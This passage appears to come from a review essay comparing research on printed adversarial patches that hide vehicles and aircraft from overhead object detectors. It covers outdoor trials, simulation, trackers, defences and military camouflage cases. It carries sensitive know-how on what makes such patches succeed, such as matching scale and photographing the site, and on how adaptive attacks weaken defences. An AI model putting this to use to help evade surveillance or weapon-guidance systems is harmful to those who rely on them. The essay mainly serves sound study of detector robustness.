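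and the patch would be about 11 pixels across instead of 160. To make it fill 160 pixels, the drone would have to descend to about 8 m. The Jeep would then be several hundred pixels long, whereas a car in the satellite images is about 15 pixels long, and the detector would hardly recognise it. This fits with what happened in the phone pictures. A close-up of the sheet alone can show the pattern at any size, but a picture that includes the whole Jeep can't show both the Jeep and the patch at the sizes they had in the satellite images.

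A much smaller change defeated the patch digitally. Hartnett and colleagues pasted it into an xView image, where it worked, but it stopped working when they shrank it to 89.5 per cent of its size. It also stopped working when they left the patch alone and shrank the image behind it. They tried several ways of resizing and showed the one that weakened the patch least, so the result doesn't seem to depend on the software.

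This fragility is less surprising given that the optimisation always pasted this pattern in at exactly the same size, so it didn't favour patterns that worked at other sizes. Hartnett and colleagues used Lee and Kolter's attack method, which normally averages over different sizes and conditions, but they left out this averaging for every patch except one. For that patch, they varied the size between half and double and saw no improvement outdoors. But with the field of view assumed above, the patch would have been about one fifteenth of its original width in pixels, far outside that range.

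The failed trial is therefore good evidence that a patch designed for one scale has no effect at a very different one, but much weaker evidence about whether a patch works when the attacker gets the scale roughly right.

### Which assumptions could explain the difference

| | Du and colleagues | Hartnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | YOLOv3 trained on COWC | Four versions of Faster R-CNN, one trained on COWC |
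| Attacker's access | Full copy | Full copy of one version, transfer to the other three |
| Photographs of the site | 780 of the side street, 500 of the car park | None |
| Camera height | 40 m and 60 m | Mostly 122 m |
| Aim of the optimisation | Lower the highest objectness score | Increase the detector's overall error |
| Changes of size in the optimisation | Small ones, around the patch's real size in the picture | None, except for one patch |
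| Printed patch | Sheet of 1.19 by 0.84 m, or strips | Mainly a 1.22 m square |
| How they judged success | Fall in the score | Missed vehicles or false boxes |

The two papers differ on everything in this table, so comparing them cannot prove which difference was decisive, though some explanations fit the evidence better than others.

The type of detector is an unlikely cause. Optimised patches greatly reduced the performance of both types in digital tests, and one of Hartnett and colleagues' detectors was trained on the same collection of car photographs as Du and colleagues' detector. Height alone also seems an insufficient explanation. A patch seen from 122 m has fewer pixels than one seen from 40 m and would lose fine detail, but the patches on the Jeep also failed in a phone picture taken from nearby.

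Du and colleagues designed their roof patch to hide the car beneath it. Hartnett and colleagues used a method poorly suited to hiding whatever carries the patch, so a patch designed for hiding might have hidden the Jeep better. But their patches also failed at what they were designed to do, since the false boxes that the method normally produces didn't appear.

Photographs of the site could help an attacker by showing the background and how large a car and a patch will appear in the picture. Hartnett and colleagues' digital test suggests that the background was less important than the size, since their patch worked when they pasted it into desert images they had not used to optimise it. Du and colleagues knew the size almost exactly because their photographs came from the same places and heights as the later videos.

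Neglect of scale is thus the best single explanation for the failed trial, and knowledge of the site probably helped the successful one mainly by supplying the right scale. This is an inference, because nobody has repeated either trial with only the assumption about scale changed.

The two conclusions then apply to different attackers. Du and colleagues' results apply to an attacker who has the detector and can photograph the site from the surveillance camera's viewpoint, for example from another window of the building where a fixed traffic camera is mounted. Hartnett and colleagues' results apply to one who has the detector but has not accounted for the camera's height and lens. A driver worried about a police drone would probably fall between the two, with a rough idea of the height but no photographs from the drone's position, and neither trial tested that case.

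Hartnett and colleagues conjecture that even vastly greater resources would not produce a patch that works across a wide range of real conditions. They do not claim that every physical attack on an overhead detector would fail. They also state that adversarial examples pose no serious threat to such detectors, at least with current models and methods. That statement is harder to defend because it rests on one attack method, which they applied without its main safeguard against changing conditions.

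### Later papers and the count of trials

The outdoor results in Woo and Lee's 2026 paper appear to be those of Du and colleagues' trial rather than an independent confirmation of it. The paper describes printed patches on three cars, filmed from a ten-storey building and from a drone at 60 m, and reports that they lowered the detector's scores. The caption of its outdoor results table cites Du and colleagues' paper (its reference 30), and all eleven score ratios match that paper's to three decimal places.

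The video totals also match. Woo and Lee report 5,225 frames for the side street and 2,126 for the car park. Du and colleagues recorded 4,699 side-street frames with patches and 526 without, a total of 5,225, and their car-park videos of 1,084 and 1,042 frames total 2,126. Woo and Lee's outdoor figures evidently come from Du and colleagues, so they shouldn't count as a replication.

Woo and Lee do add a digital replication. They optimised new patches on side-street photographs that appear to come from the data Du and colleagues made public, and got similar cuts in the objectness score.

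| Side street, pasted patches | Du and colleagues | Woo and Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised roof patch | 71.2% | 72.6% |
| Random roof patch | 29.0% | 29.1% |
| Optimised strips | 81.4% | 85.5% |
| Random strips | 22.0% | 20.7% |

This makes it unlikely that the original digital results were a fluke of one optimisation run, but it adds no evidence on whether the patches work after printing. Woo and Lee's main finding is that strips work best digitally and roof patches work best outdoors. This finding combines their own digital results with outdoor results from Du and colleagues, who had already reported the same reversal.

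*ARMOR* is harder to classify. It reports tests of printed roof patches on the side street against three versions of YOLOv3. The first was trained on COWC but not on images of the street, the second was trained further on photographs of the street, and the third included the paper's proposed defence. The attacker made the patch using the first version and pictures of the site.

| YOLOv3 version | Mean confidence, no patch | Mean confidence, printed patch |
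|---|---|---|
| Not trained on the street | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Trained on the street | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| Trained with the defence | 0.92 | 0.75 |

The paper doesn't make clear whether its researchers printed and filmed new patches or reused Du and colleagues' videos. If these results are new, they are the strongest outdoor evidence for the attack. They also suggest that training the detector on local images gives its owner some protection, though not enough to keep the average above 0.5. The figures without a patch are identical to those for the 63 stored test photographs, so the comparison is apparently between all the cars in those photographs and the cars that carried patches in the video. The comparison doesn't include a printed random pattern either.

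A confidence of 0.01 is also much lower than Du and colleagues' results would suggest, since their strongest side-street patch left about a fifth of the car's score. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and until someone does, it seems wiser not to count this as a third trial. Another test in the same paper did involve new filming, of palm-sized cars driven by pull-back motors to produce motion blur. The printed patch lowered the first detector's mean confidence from 0.92 to 0.11, so blur doesn't necessarily defeat a patch, at least at that scale.

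No trial published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested printed patches on full-size vehicles against a current detector. YOLOv3 dates from 2018, and Faster R-CNN is older. *ARMOR* includes YOLOv11n, a small detector released in 2024, but only with patches pasted into images. A patch made on YOLOv3 lowered YOLOv11n's mean confidence from 0.66 to 0.55 after training on the street, and the paper reports no comparison with a random pattern. The other recent physical test, by Shrestha and colleagues, used model cars and found no effect on RetinaNet.

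The failed trial has also had less influence on this later work than the successful one. Neither Woo and Lee nor *ARMOR* cites it, and *ARMOR* describes the weakness of aerial detectors as straightforward to exploit, citing Du and colleagues. Someone counting papers in 2026 might conclude that three studies had confirmed the attack outdoors, but all three may have used the same set of videos.

### Unmatched conditions and the case for simulation

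Even two careful outdoor trials would be hard to compare. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *PADetBench*, argue that researchers can't hold conditions constant outdoors, so most comparisons between physical attacks don't test them under the same conditions. They show published comparisons in which the pictures differ in viewing angle and shadow, both of which can mislead a detector even without a patch. Outdoor tests are also slow and expensive, which limits how many conditions a group can try. Printing and photographing a pattern also degrades it in ways that are hard to predict or control.

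The same problem exists within a single trial. If cloud cover changed between Du and colleagues' videos with and without a patch, the score ratio includes the effect of that change as well as the effect of the patch.

Lian and colleagues propose simulation instead. Their benchmark uses CARLA, a driving simulator that lets researchers fix the weather and the positions of the sun and camera. It renders each scene from the same viewpoint with a clean object, with random noise on the object and with each adversarial pattern, so any difference between the images comes from the pattern. The benchmark covers 23 attacks and 48 detectors, and the group ran more than 8,000 evaluations, far more than would be practical with real cars and drones.

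Simulation would solve several of the problems described above. It would supply a matched control for every picture, which Du and colleagues lacked. It would also have revealed Hartnett and colleagues' scale error before they hired a drone, because a simulator renders the patch at its physical size on the vehicle. A 1.2 m square would have looked as small in the simulated picture as it did in the desert.

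Simulation can't replace the outdoor trial entirely, however. In slightly simplified notation, Lian and colleagues describe what the detector receives from a physical pattern *δ* as

$$T_{\text{camera}}\big(T_{\text{print}}(\delta)\big)$$

where $T_{\text{print}}$ covers the changes made in turning the file into an object and $T_{\text{camera}}$ covers those made in photographing it. Their benchmark imports each pattern into the simulator as a surface texture. This largely skips the printing step and replaces the real camera with a simulated one. The unpredictable losses that they give as a reason for using simulation are therefore among the things that the simulation leaves out. A patch could do well in the benchmark and fail on paper, or the reverse, as the uneven effects of the printer's colours in Shrestha and colleagues' study suggest.

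Shrestha and colleagues cite this argument as the reason for running their main tests in a simulated city. Their paired photographs of model cars also suggest a way to match conditions without a simulator, because the light and exposure were the same within each pair. A full-size trial could do something similar by hovering a drone over a parked car and placing an optimised sheet, a random one and a plain one on the car's roof in turn. Wind would move the drone slightly and the light might change, but conditions would match much more closely than they do between two separate videos.

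A simulator could also test the explanation based on scale. Researchers could render one car at 40, 60 and 122 m with four patches, two made for the right size in the picture and two for the wrong size, with one of each pair made using photographs of the site. If both patches with the right scale worked, an attacker would need to know only the camera's approximate height and lens. If only the one made with site photographs worked, Du and colleagues' result would apply mainly to areas watched by fixed cameras and other places that an attacker can photograph in advance.

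## What else stands between a missed detection and a missed object

The outdoor trials measured what a detector reported about a car in individual frames. Before its user concludes that no car is there, a surveillance system may check again a moment later, from another side, or with another kind of sensor. It may also look for patches as well as cars. How much each check helps depends on whether the pattern that defeats the detector also defeats the check.

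### Ten frames and one patch

Suppose a patch makes the detector miss a car with probability 0.8 in any one frame, and a single detection in ten frames is enough to alert somebody. If the misses were independent, like separate throws of a die, the car would escape all ten frames with probability

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$$

or about 11 per cent. A patch with an impressive success rate per frame would then fail on roughly nine passes out of ten.

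But successive frames of the same car aren't like separate throws. The pattern, detector and camera stay the same, and the light and angle barely change in a third of a second. If the patch lowers the car's score to 0.3 in one frame, the score in the next will probably be close to 0.3 as well. Conditions differ much more between one pass and another. Let *q* be the miss probability per frame during a particular pass. The chance of escaping *n* frames is then the average of $q^n$ over all passes, and

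$$\operatorname{mean}(q^n) \ge \big(\operatorname{mean}(q)\big)^n$$

The two sides are equal only if *q* is the same in every pass. In each row of this invented example, the average miss rate per frame is 0.8.

| Miss rate per frame | Escapes all of 10 frames | Escapes all of 100 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 in every pass | 10.7% | Almost never |
| 0.9 in half the passes, 0.7 in the rest | 18.8% | Almost never |
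| 0.98 in three quarters of passes, 0.26 in the rest | 61.3% | 9.9% |
| 1 in four fifths of passes, 0 in the rest | 80% | 80% |

The results of the aerial trials are averages over frames, so they can't show which row is closest to reality. Du and colleagues' car-park results suggest that passes vary considerably, since the same design worked far better on one car than on another.

Variation within a pass has the opposite effect. If the patch always works in five of the ten frames and works with probability 0.6 in the other five, the average is still 0.8, but the car escapes only 7.8 per cent of the time. A drone that changes height and angle while filming is therefore harder to evade than one that hovers. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, a decal that usually worked at one height almost never worked when the height changed by 30 m.

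### What a tracker adds

In self-driving cars, a tracker usually starts following an object only after the detector has found it in several consecutive frames, and drops it only after a long run of misses, according to *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019). For video at 30 frames per second, the paper cites settings of 6 frames to start tracking and 60 missed frames to stop.

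The second number makes it very hard to hide an object that the system is already following. Jia and colleagues conclude that an attack would need to succeed in at least 98 per cent of frames. Even at that rate, if misses were independent, the detector would miss the object in 60 consecutive frames only about 30 per cent of the time.

A car with a patch on its roof usually has the patch before the drone arrives, so the tracker isn't following the car yet. The number of detections needed to start a track therefore matters more, and requiring several favours the attacker. If the detector finds the car in a fifth of frames, independently, a one-minute pass has only about a 9 per cent chance of containing six detections in a row. A system that raised an alert at the first detection would almost certainly catch the same car. Requiring several detections reduces false alarms, but it also discards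 many of the isolated detections that would have revealed the car.

The best-known evidence that tracking defeats patches comes from road signs. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed five published attacks on stop signs, measured detection rates at a range of distances and fed those rates into a driving simulator. One attack had an average success rate of 71 per cent, but none of the five made the simulated car run a stop sign.

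Much of that 71 per cent came from distance. It is the average over nine ranges, and in the five furthest the detector never found the sign even without the attack. The miss rate for the normal sign, averaged the same way, is 66 per cent. At 5 to 10 m, the detector always found the normal sign and still found the attacked one in 90 per cent of frames. The simulator also dropped detections at random within each range, which assumes that misses in different frames are independent. That is probably untrue for a printed pattern. Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the car's braking distance and raised the violation rate by around 70 percentage points, so using a tracker does not guarantee protection against these attacks.

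An attacker can also target the tracker. In tests on 20 driving videos, Jia and colleagues removed the detector's box around a vehicle and created a false one slightly to the side, so that the tracker followed the wrong path. Attacking three frames was nearly always enough. However, they calculated a new pattern for each frame, and a printed patch can't change between frames.

Other checks look for sudden changes between frames. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) compares the detector's output for the current frame with its output for an earlier one. This works if the patch enters the view between the two frames and makes the other objects vanish. A roof patch enters the view together with the car it hides, so there may be no sudden change. Xie and colleagues also account for such checks in their umbrella attack by favouring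 smooth changes from one frame to the next during optimisation.

### Other angles, other sensors and a second detector

A patch on a car's roof does nothing against a street-level camera, which sees the car from the side. Wang and colleagues' 2022 survey lists dependence on a particular view among the practical limits of patches. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) proposes painting the whole vehicle instead, but a natural-looking version still lost some of its effect from certain angles.

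Infrared cameras are a more serious obstacle. According to *CDUPatch* (2025), patches designed only for visible light fail in infrared. *CDUPatch* measured how printed colours appear to an infrared camera, trained a network to predict that appearance for other patterns, and used it to try to make a single printed patch that works in both visible-light and infrared images. This is physically plausible, since dark colours warm up more than light ones in the sun, but it should work less well at night or under cloud. A later paper, *MEC-Patch* (2026), bases its design on emissivity, which is how readily a material gives off heat. A radar image depends on how surfaces reflect radio waves, so ink colours should make no difference to it, and the attacker would need a separate device.

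The rule for combining sensors matters as much as their number. An attacker has to defeat both sensors if the system reports a vehicle when either one finds it, but only one if the system reports a vehicle only when both agree. Owners who want fewer false alarms have a reason to require agreement, which makes the system easier to evade than either sensor alone.

The same applies to running two detectors on the same picture. Two sizes of YOLOv5 would add little protection because patches transfer so well between them. A detector from another family would probably add more, though Lian and colleagues' benchmark shows that this depends on the pair.

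### Finding the patch instead of the car

An optimised patch is often gaudy, and the owner can train another detector to look for it. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, tested how well this works. The study first pasted ten older patches, from Thys and colleagues and from Adhikari and colleagues, into satellite images. A detector trained to find them reached an F1 score of 0.999. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

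$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A perfect detector scores 1. This detector had trained on the same ten patches, so the result shows only that known patterns are easy to recognise.

Van Etten then made 24 new patches, many of them semi-transparent, and pasted them onto cars, vans, trucks and buses in drone photographs. The vehicle detector's F1 fell from 0.55 without patches to an average of 0.38 with them. A patch detector trained on 10 of the patches averaged an F1 of 0.68 across all 24. Van Etten therefore calls the patches 24 per cent more detectable than the objects they were meant to hide.

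That comparison somewhat favors the patch detector, because the vehicle detector also had to tell vans from trucks, and its 0.55 is a mean over four classes. On cars alone it scored 0.72, so a car without a patch was slightly easier to find than the average patch. A fairer comparison for the owner is between the patch and the vehicle under it, and the patch was easier to find for 20 of the 24 designs.

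The exceptions include two black-and-white patches, which the patch detector found with F1 scores of only 0.12 and 0.13. One of them also reduced vehicle detection more than any other patch in the study. Van Etten suspects that the patch detector missed them because it had trained mostly on coloured patterns, but two of the ten training patches have "gray" in their names, so that may not be the whole explanation. A patch detector may be much weaker against a new kind of pattern than its average score suggests.

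The study also doesn't measure how often the patch detector would raise an alarm in ordinary use, when hardly any car carries a patch. Suppose one image tile in 10,000 contains a patch and the detector raises a false alarm on one tile in 1,000. Even if it finds every patch, the operator will see about ten false alarms for each real one. The alerts may still be worthwhile, because they give the operator a reason to check tiles where a car went undetected.

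### The cost of looking natural

An attacker can respond by making the patch less conspicuous. Van Etten found that larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better but were easier to spot. In *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets*, Wise and Plested (2022) limit how visible the colours can be while optimising a patch for aircraft and other large equipment. Visibility is harder to limit on an aircraft's wing than in an image file because the attacker has less control over the printed colours and the light.

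Each such limit leaves the program fewer patterns to choose from. *CNCA* (2024) generates vehicle camouflage from a written description and lets the user choose how natural it looks. In its tests, the more natural versions were weaker attacks. *CapGen* (2024) points out that a pattern that blends in at one place may stand out at another, which is a problem for a car because it moves between places.

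In Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, the printing and design restrictions described earlier cut the success rate of a 2 m patch from 55.5 to 22.3 per cent of near-vertical views, although the restricted patch was optimised for twice as many steps. Making the patch look ordinary accounts for only part of that drop.

A natural-looking patch makes sense mainly against a human analyst or a patch detector that raises an alert. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared natural-looking and obvious patches on pictures of pedestrians. Without any defence, the detectors' average precision for people was 34 per cent with Thys and colleagues' obvious patch and 73 per cent with a natural-looking one. Six defences raised the figure for the obvious patch to between 52 and 74 per cent, but made little difference for the natural-looking patch,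 where it was between 68 and 83 per cent. Natural-looking patches are thus harder to remove, but the obvious patch still reduced precision more under each of the six defences.

### Masking, guarantees and training

*IPG* (2025) sorts patch defences into three groups: finding and removing the patch, certified defence, and training the detector to withstand patches.

To remove a patch, a program locates it, usually by its texture or with a second network, and paints over it before the detector runs. This can work very well on pedestrians, where the best method in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark raised average precision from 31 to 77 per cent over eleven detectors. Results on aerial images are worse. *ARMOR* tested PAD, one of the benchmark's strongest methods, on pictures of cars in a side street. In the example it shows, PAD found one of two patches, and the detector still missed the car whose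 patch PAD had covered. A mask over a roof hides much of what an overhead camera can see of a car, so removing the pattern doesn't restore the detection.

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch within stated limits can hide certain objects. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes one such defence, DetectorGuard, which runs a separate check for signs of objects across the picture and raises an alert if none of the detector's boxes accounts for them. Performance on clean pictures fell by less than 1 per cent. Another method, ObjectSeeker, goes through the possible patch positions, covering parts of the picture each time.

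The proof holds only within its assumptions. Zheng and colleagues note that certified methods have to fix the number and size of the patches in advance, and that the computation ObjectSeeker needs grows exponentially with the number. In their test with one patch and YOLOv3, the two certified methods reached 68.5 and 69.2 per cent average precision, compared with about 87 per cent for the best methods without a guarantee. They tested on images of pedestrians, not aerial images. A mask large enough to hide a patch on a car's roof might also hide most of the car, so a guarantee for a person holding a board may not apply to the car.

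Adversarial training can take too much computation. A patch could go in so many places that, according to *IPG*, making a new one at every training step is impractical for detectors. *ARMOR* tried a version of adversarial training with a few hundred labelled images and found the training highly unstable. It then replaced the optimised patches with random ones, which take almost no computation to make, and blacked out everything outside the labelled boxes for part of the training, so that the detector would learn to rely on the car itself. The table gives the mean confidence for cars in stored pictures of the street.

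| How the detector was trained | No patch | Patch made on another model | Patch made on this detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the street, with simulated weather | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| The same, with random patches on the cars | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Full *ARMOR* training | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

In the first row, where the patch was made on that detector, mean confidence was only 0.14 but average precision was 0.95, so the cars scored very low but still mostly above everything else in the picture. In principle, a user could recover most of them by lowering the threshold, without retraining. This might not work on more varied scenes, since the test used 63 pictures of a single street.

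*ARMOR*'s training can also make the detector worse when there is no patch. In the test with moving toy cars, mean confidence without a patch was 0.95 for the ordinary detector and 0.65 for *ARMOR*, compared with 0.23 and 0.59 with a printed patch. If patches are rare, an owner who films fast traffic could easily lose more than they gain from this training.

### Attackers who know about the defence

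A defence that stops existing patches may fail against an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the defence. For instance, if a program recognises patches by their rough texture, an attacker can optimise a smooth one. Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks substantially weakened many of the defences they tested.

PAD held up better, which they attribute to its complexity. It uses a large image-segmentation model, which makes it hard for the attacker's program to work out which colour changes would help. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because Shrestha and colleagues' failed Swin run also looked like robustness until they changed the optimisation. An attacker using a different method, or patches transferred from elsewhere, might not need to learn from PAD which colour changes help.

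*ARMOR* tests more thoroughly, changing its own attack in five ways, one after another. Mean confidence was 0.62 under the original attack and between 0.48 and 0.66 under the variants. The strongest variant, which started from random colours instead of an existing patch, lowered it to 0.48. That is below the usual threshold of 0.5, so the attacker would probably hide a good many cars, and a sixth variant might hide more.

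The rival defences scored between 0.14 and 0.30 in the same part of the study. Most of them were tested against a patch optimised on the underlying detector, which did not account for the masking or compression the defence added. A fully adaptive attack could have lowered their scores further, so testing them this way probably doesn't exaggerate *ARMOR*'s lead.

An owner who has a photograph of a patch can also add it to the training pictures. A universal patch is especially vulnerable, because a single captured sheet reveals the pattern on every vehicle that uses it. Zheng and colleagues retrained three defences on a large collection of patches and raised average precision by a mean of about 15 points. One of them, Adyolo, still reached only 22 and 38 per cent against two kinds of patch missing from the collection. Retraining therefore works best against patterns the owner has already seen,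 and the attacker can print a new one.

### Systems with few of these layers

A military organisation might combine drone video with infrared, radar and trained analysts, while a city that counts cars from a rooftop camera may have none of these. *ARMOR* points out that every count, track and alert in such a system comes from the detector's output, so nothing later in the system can restore a car the detector misses. The harm, though, may be only a slightly wrong traffic figure.

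A missed detection matters more on a small drone that finds a vehicle and steers towards it using only its own camera and computer, because the drone may have no radio link to an analyst and no second sensor. Its computer also limits the choice of detector. YOLOv11n, the small detector that *ARMOR* tested, takes up 5 MB, compared with 241 MB for YOLOv3. The defence PAD needed about 30 seconds per picture in Zheng and colleagues' tests, during which a drone flying at 15 m/s would cover 450 m. Even the fastest defence in the benchmark took 44 milliseconds, longer than the 33 milliseconds between frames at 30 frames per second, and a drone's computer would probably be slower.

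Such a drone still gets repeated frames, and its approach changes the size and angle of the patch, so the pattern has to work over a wide range of views. Defences built into training also add no running time. With *ARMOR*'s training, the small YOLOv11n detector had a mean confidence of 0.68 both without a patch and with one transferred from YOLOv3. The test used stored pictures from a fixed camera and did not include a patch made specifically for YOLOv11n.

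## Whether a simpler disguise would do as well

Someone who wants to hide a vehicle from an overhead camera could put it in a shed, throw a net over it or repaint it instead of using an optimised pattern. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that research on adversarial attacks has to take such alternatives into account if it claims to be about security. Hartnett and colleagues, who cite them, consider a proposed use of a physical attack contrived if the same attacker could do something easier or more effective.

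### The argument from easier attacks

Gilmer and colleagues criticized papers on defending against very small changes to an image. They found well over fifty that assumed the attacker was given a randomly chosen picture and a strict limit on how far to alter it. A patch is large and obvious, so it doesn't fit those rules. Gilmer and colleagues mention patches only in passing, but their reasoning applies to patches too.

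The argument for a simpler disguise assumes that attackers want a real-world result and pick the easiest method that works. A person who tampers with a stop sign wants a self-driving car to run it, and causing a detector error is only one way to do that. Gilmer and colleagues show a photograph of a stop sign lying on the ground. Knocking a sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning, and it works in any light and from any camera angle.

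The argument also assumes that the attacker can use the easier method. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what restricts them. Some may have to make a change that nobody could notice even beside the original, some only have to avoid looking suspicious, and some can do whatever they like. They looked for a real product whose attackers would need an unnoticeable change and found no compelling example. The restrictions on a vehicle under aerial surveillance are more practical. The vehicle may have to stay drivable, or its crew may need to remove the disguise within minutes.

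The easier method also has to work as well as the patch. Gilmer and colleagues discuss a proposal for licence plates that mislead traffic-camera software. A person might review the photograph if the software misreads the plate, so a driver would do better to obscure the plate with something like mud, which would also stop the reviewer from reading it. A net over a truck has the same advantage over a patch on its roof, because it can also fool a human analyst.

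If all of this holds, the patch solves a problem that no attacker has. The claims about what attackers want and how they choose are hard to dispute. Whether anything rules out the simpler disguise depends on the case, and none of the aerial trials tested whether it works as well as the patch. Gilmer and colleagues call their examples sketches and don't claim to know all the relevant facts about the systems involved.

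Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, holds a partly different view. He thinks it matters for security whether an error is easy to find, repeatable and shared between many models. A working patch would be repeatable because anyone with the file can print another copy, but anyone can copy a paint scheme too.

### An aircraft, a truck and a private car

An air force that wants to hide a parked aircraft controls the site and has time to prepare. A hangar is the obvious choice if one is big enough. Otherwise the crew could use a net, but Adhikari and colleagues point out that large objects are difficult to cover quickly and that the outline may remain recognisable under the net. A patch could have an advantage over a net in this case.

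The air force could also add decoys. Russia has painted silhouettes of Tu-95 bombers on the tarmac of its Engels-2 air base, according to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024). An earlier article in The War Zone argued that such paintings are clearly distinguishable from real aircraft in high-resolution commercial satellite images. They might still fool a detector that has learned the shape of a bomber from above, even if a careful analyst may not be fooled, but nobody seems to have published a test. A painted bomber doesn't hide the real one, so it only helps if the enemy wastes time or a missile on it.

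A truck on the move can't hide in a hangar, and a loose net would get in the way. But a military truck on its own side's roads doesn't need to look innocent, so its crew can paint the whole vehicle. Paint works on the sides as well as the roof, stays on at speed and needs no flat panel. A roof patch would be worth the trouble only if it worked better than paint.

The driver of a private car shares the road with other drivers and the police, which rules out most military camouflage, but a garish sheet on the roof also attracts attention. It's also unclear what the driver would gain from the patch. Someone who fears being followed mainly wants to avoid being identified, and a detector that labels every car "car" doesn't identify anyone. Borrowing another car or parking indoors would help more. The patch makes sense only if an automatic system acts on the mere presence of a car, for example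 in an area that is supposed to be empty. *ARMOR* assumes a driver who wants one car to go unreported in ordinary street traffic, and this attacker is therefore among the hardest to justify.

### A patch instead of a net

Adhikari and colleagues make the most direct case for replacing nets with patches. Most of them worked at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, and two worked at the Dutch Ministry of Defence. They attacked a YOLOv2 model that others had trained on DOTA, a public collection of overhead images. They tried to hide all types of aircraft with a single pattern. They optimised each patch on 2,200 image tiles and tested it on 850 others.

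They varied the size and position of the patch because, they say, a patch that has to cover much of an aircraft offers no advantage over a net. Patch sizes are relative to the box around the aircraft. The last two columns give the detector's average precision with a patch of random noise and with the optimised patch.

| Patch | Share of the box's area | Noise | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, on the aircraft | 4% | 52.3% | 5.6% |
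| Small, on the aircraft | 1% | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 4% | 99.0% | 83.3% |

At a setting where one in five detections is a false alarm, the large patch hid every aircraft. But a noise patch of the same size also reduced detection a lot, and the optimised pattern contributed more with the small patch (56 percentage points) than with the large one (47). Two smaller patches with about the same total area as the small one were no more effective. A less colourful version of the small patch, meant to be harder to spot, was much less effective.

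In another test, they shrank the large patch to the size of the small one. The shrunken patch reduced average precision by 23.6 points more than noise did, less than half the effect of the pattern optimised for that size. A crew that got the size wrong would therefore lose much of the benefit, whereas a net does not depend on a pattern of the right size.

Adhikari and colleagues measured these percentages against the detector's own findings on the clean images, so its score without a patch is 100 per cent by definition, and aircraft it missed from the start don't count. All the tests were digital and used only YOLOv2, which was the weakest detector in Lian and colleagues' later benchmark.

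Their conclusion that patches seem more practical than nets isn't based on a comparison with nets. The noise patch, which they describe as similar to a camouflage net, is a good size-matched control because it covers the same small area as the optimised patch. But it is a poor substitute for a net, which covers the whole aircraft.

The remaining argument for the patch is that it's smaller than a net, and that argument is reasonable. For an airliner in a box 36 m square, the large patch would be 7.2 m wide and the small one 3.6 m. The small patch would cover 13 square metres, while a net the size of the box would cover about 1,300. A crew could lay out the patch much faster, and the aircraft would be ready to leave sooner.

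Adhikari and colleagues also argue that the patch only has to fool the detector. This argument is most convincing when the search covers thousands of square kilometres and the object could be anywhere. It is less convincing for large aircraft, which spend most of their time at known airfields. An analyst can open the picture of an airfield without waiting for a detection, and would see the aircraft with a bright square on it. So the objects that are hardest to cover with a net are often the ones people are most likely to look for by eye. A patch might work better on a missile system or a large vehicle hidden in open country, but crews can usually cover those with a net.

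There is also little public evidence on how well nets work against detectors. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) collected web pictures of military vehicles under foliage, nets and multispectral camouflage. Most were ground-level close-ups with the vehicle clearly visible, so the difficulty was telling one type of vehicle from another. The paper therefore doesn't establish how a net affects detection from 100 m up. The collection included only 69 pictures of multispectral camouflage, covering four types of vehicle, which suggests that detectors trained on public images will have few examples of disguised vehicles to learn from.

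### Tyres on bombers

Russia's armed forces have apparently tried to fool machine vision with disguises that don't depend on optimisation. A satellite photograph taken on 28 August 2023 shows a Tu-95 bomber at Engels-2 with car tyres laid on its wings and fuselage. Photographs of other types of aircraft under tyres followed. More than a year later, DroneXL (2024) relayed a report from *The Barents Observer* that bombers at Olenya, inside the Arctic Circle, had up to 20 tyres on each wing.

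SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?* points out that Russia has not explained the tyres, so their purpose is an inference. The War Zone argued in 2023 that they were meant to confuse missiles that compare sensor images with stored images of their targets. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. The War Zone took this as confirmation of its explanation.

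Moore's remark is the best evidence in the case, because she was in a position to know about tests. But she offered it as an unclassified example in a discussion of how quickly users can retrain models, and she named no model and gave no miss rate. She also described how tyres affect computer vision, not why the Russians put them there.

Oleniak's *Pentagon explains why Russians protect aircraft and their designs with tires* reports another explanation, that the tyres mainly alter the aircraft's heat signature, since the Storm Shadow cruise missile uses a thermal imaging seeker. Ukrinform's *Russia covering aircraft with car tires will unlikely protect them from drones* reports that when the tyres first appeared, a drone maker whose products Ukraine had used told CNN that they might reduce the heat signature but that the aircraft would still be visible in infrared. If heat is the explanation,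 the case has little to do with patterns that fool a detector in visible light.

Nobody has published a measurement of how often a detector or missile misses an aircraft with tyres on it. Crews were still using tyres in late 2024, perhaps because they thought the tyres helped, or perhaps only because old tyres cost almost nothing.

### Striped trucks in Ukraine

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian army trucks with black-and-white stripes began to circulate on social media. The War Zone's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* describes two patterns, one of fairly straight stripes and one of leaf-like swirls, both covering most of the truck including the wheels. The patterns resemble the "dazzle" paint that the Royal Navy introduced in 1917, which made it harder for a submarine's crew to judge a ship's course and speed but didn't hide the ship.

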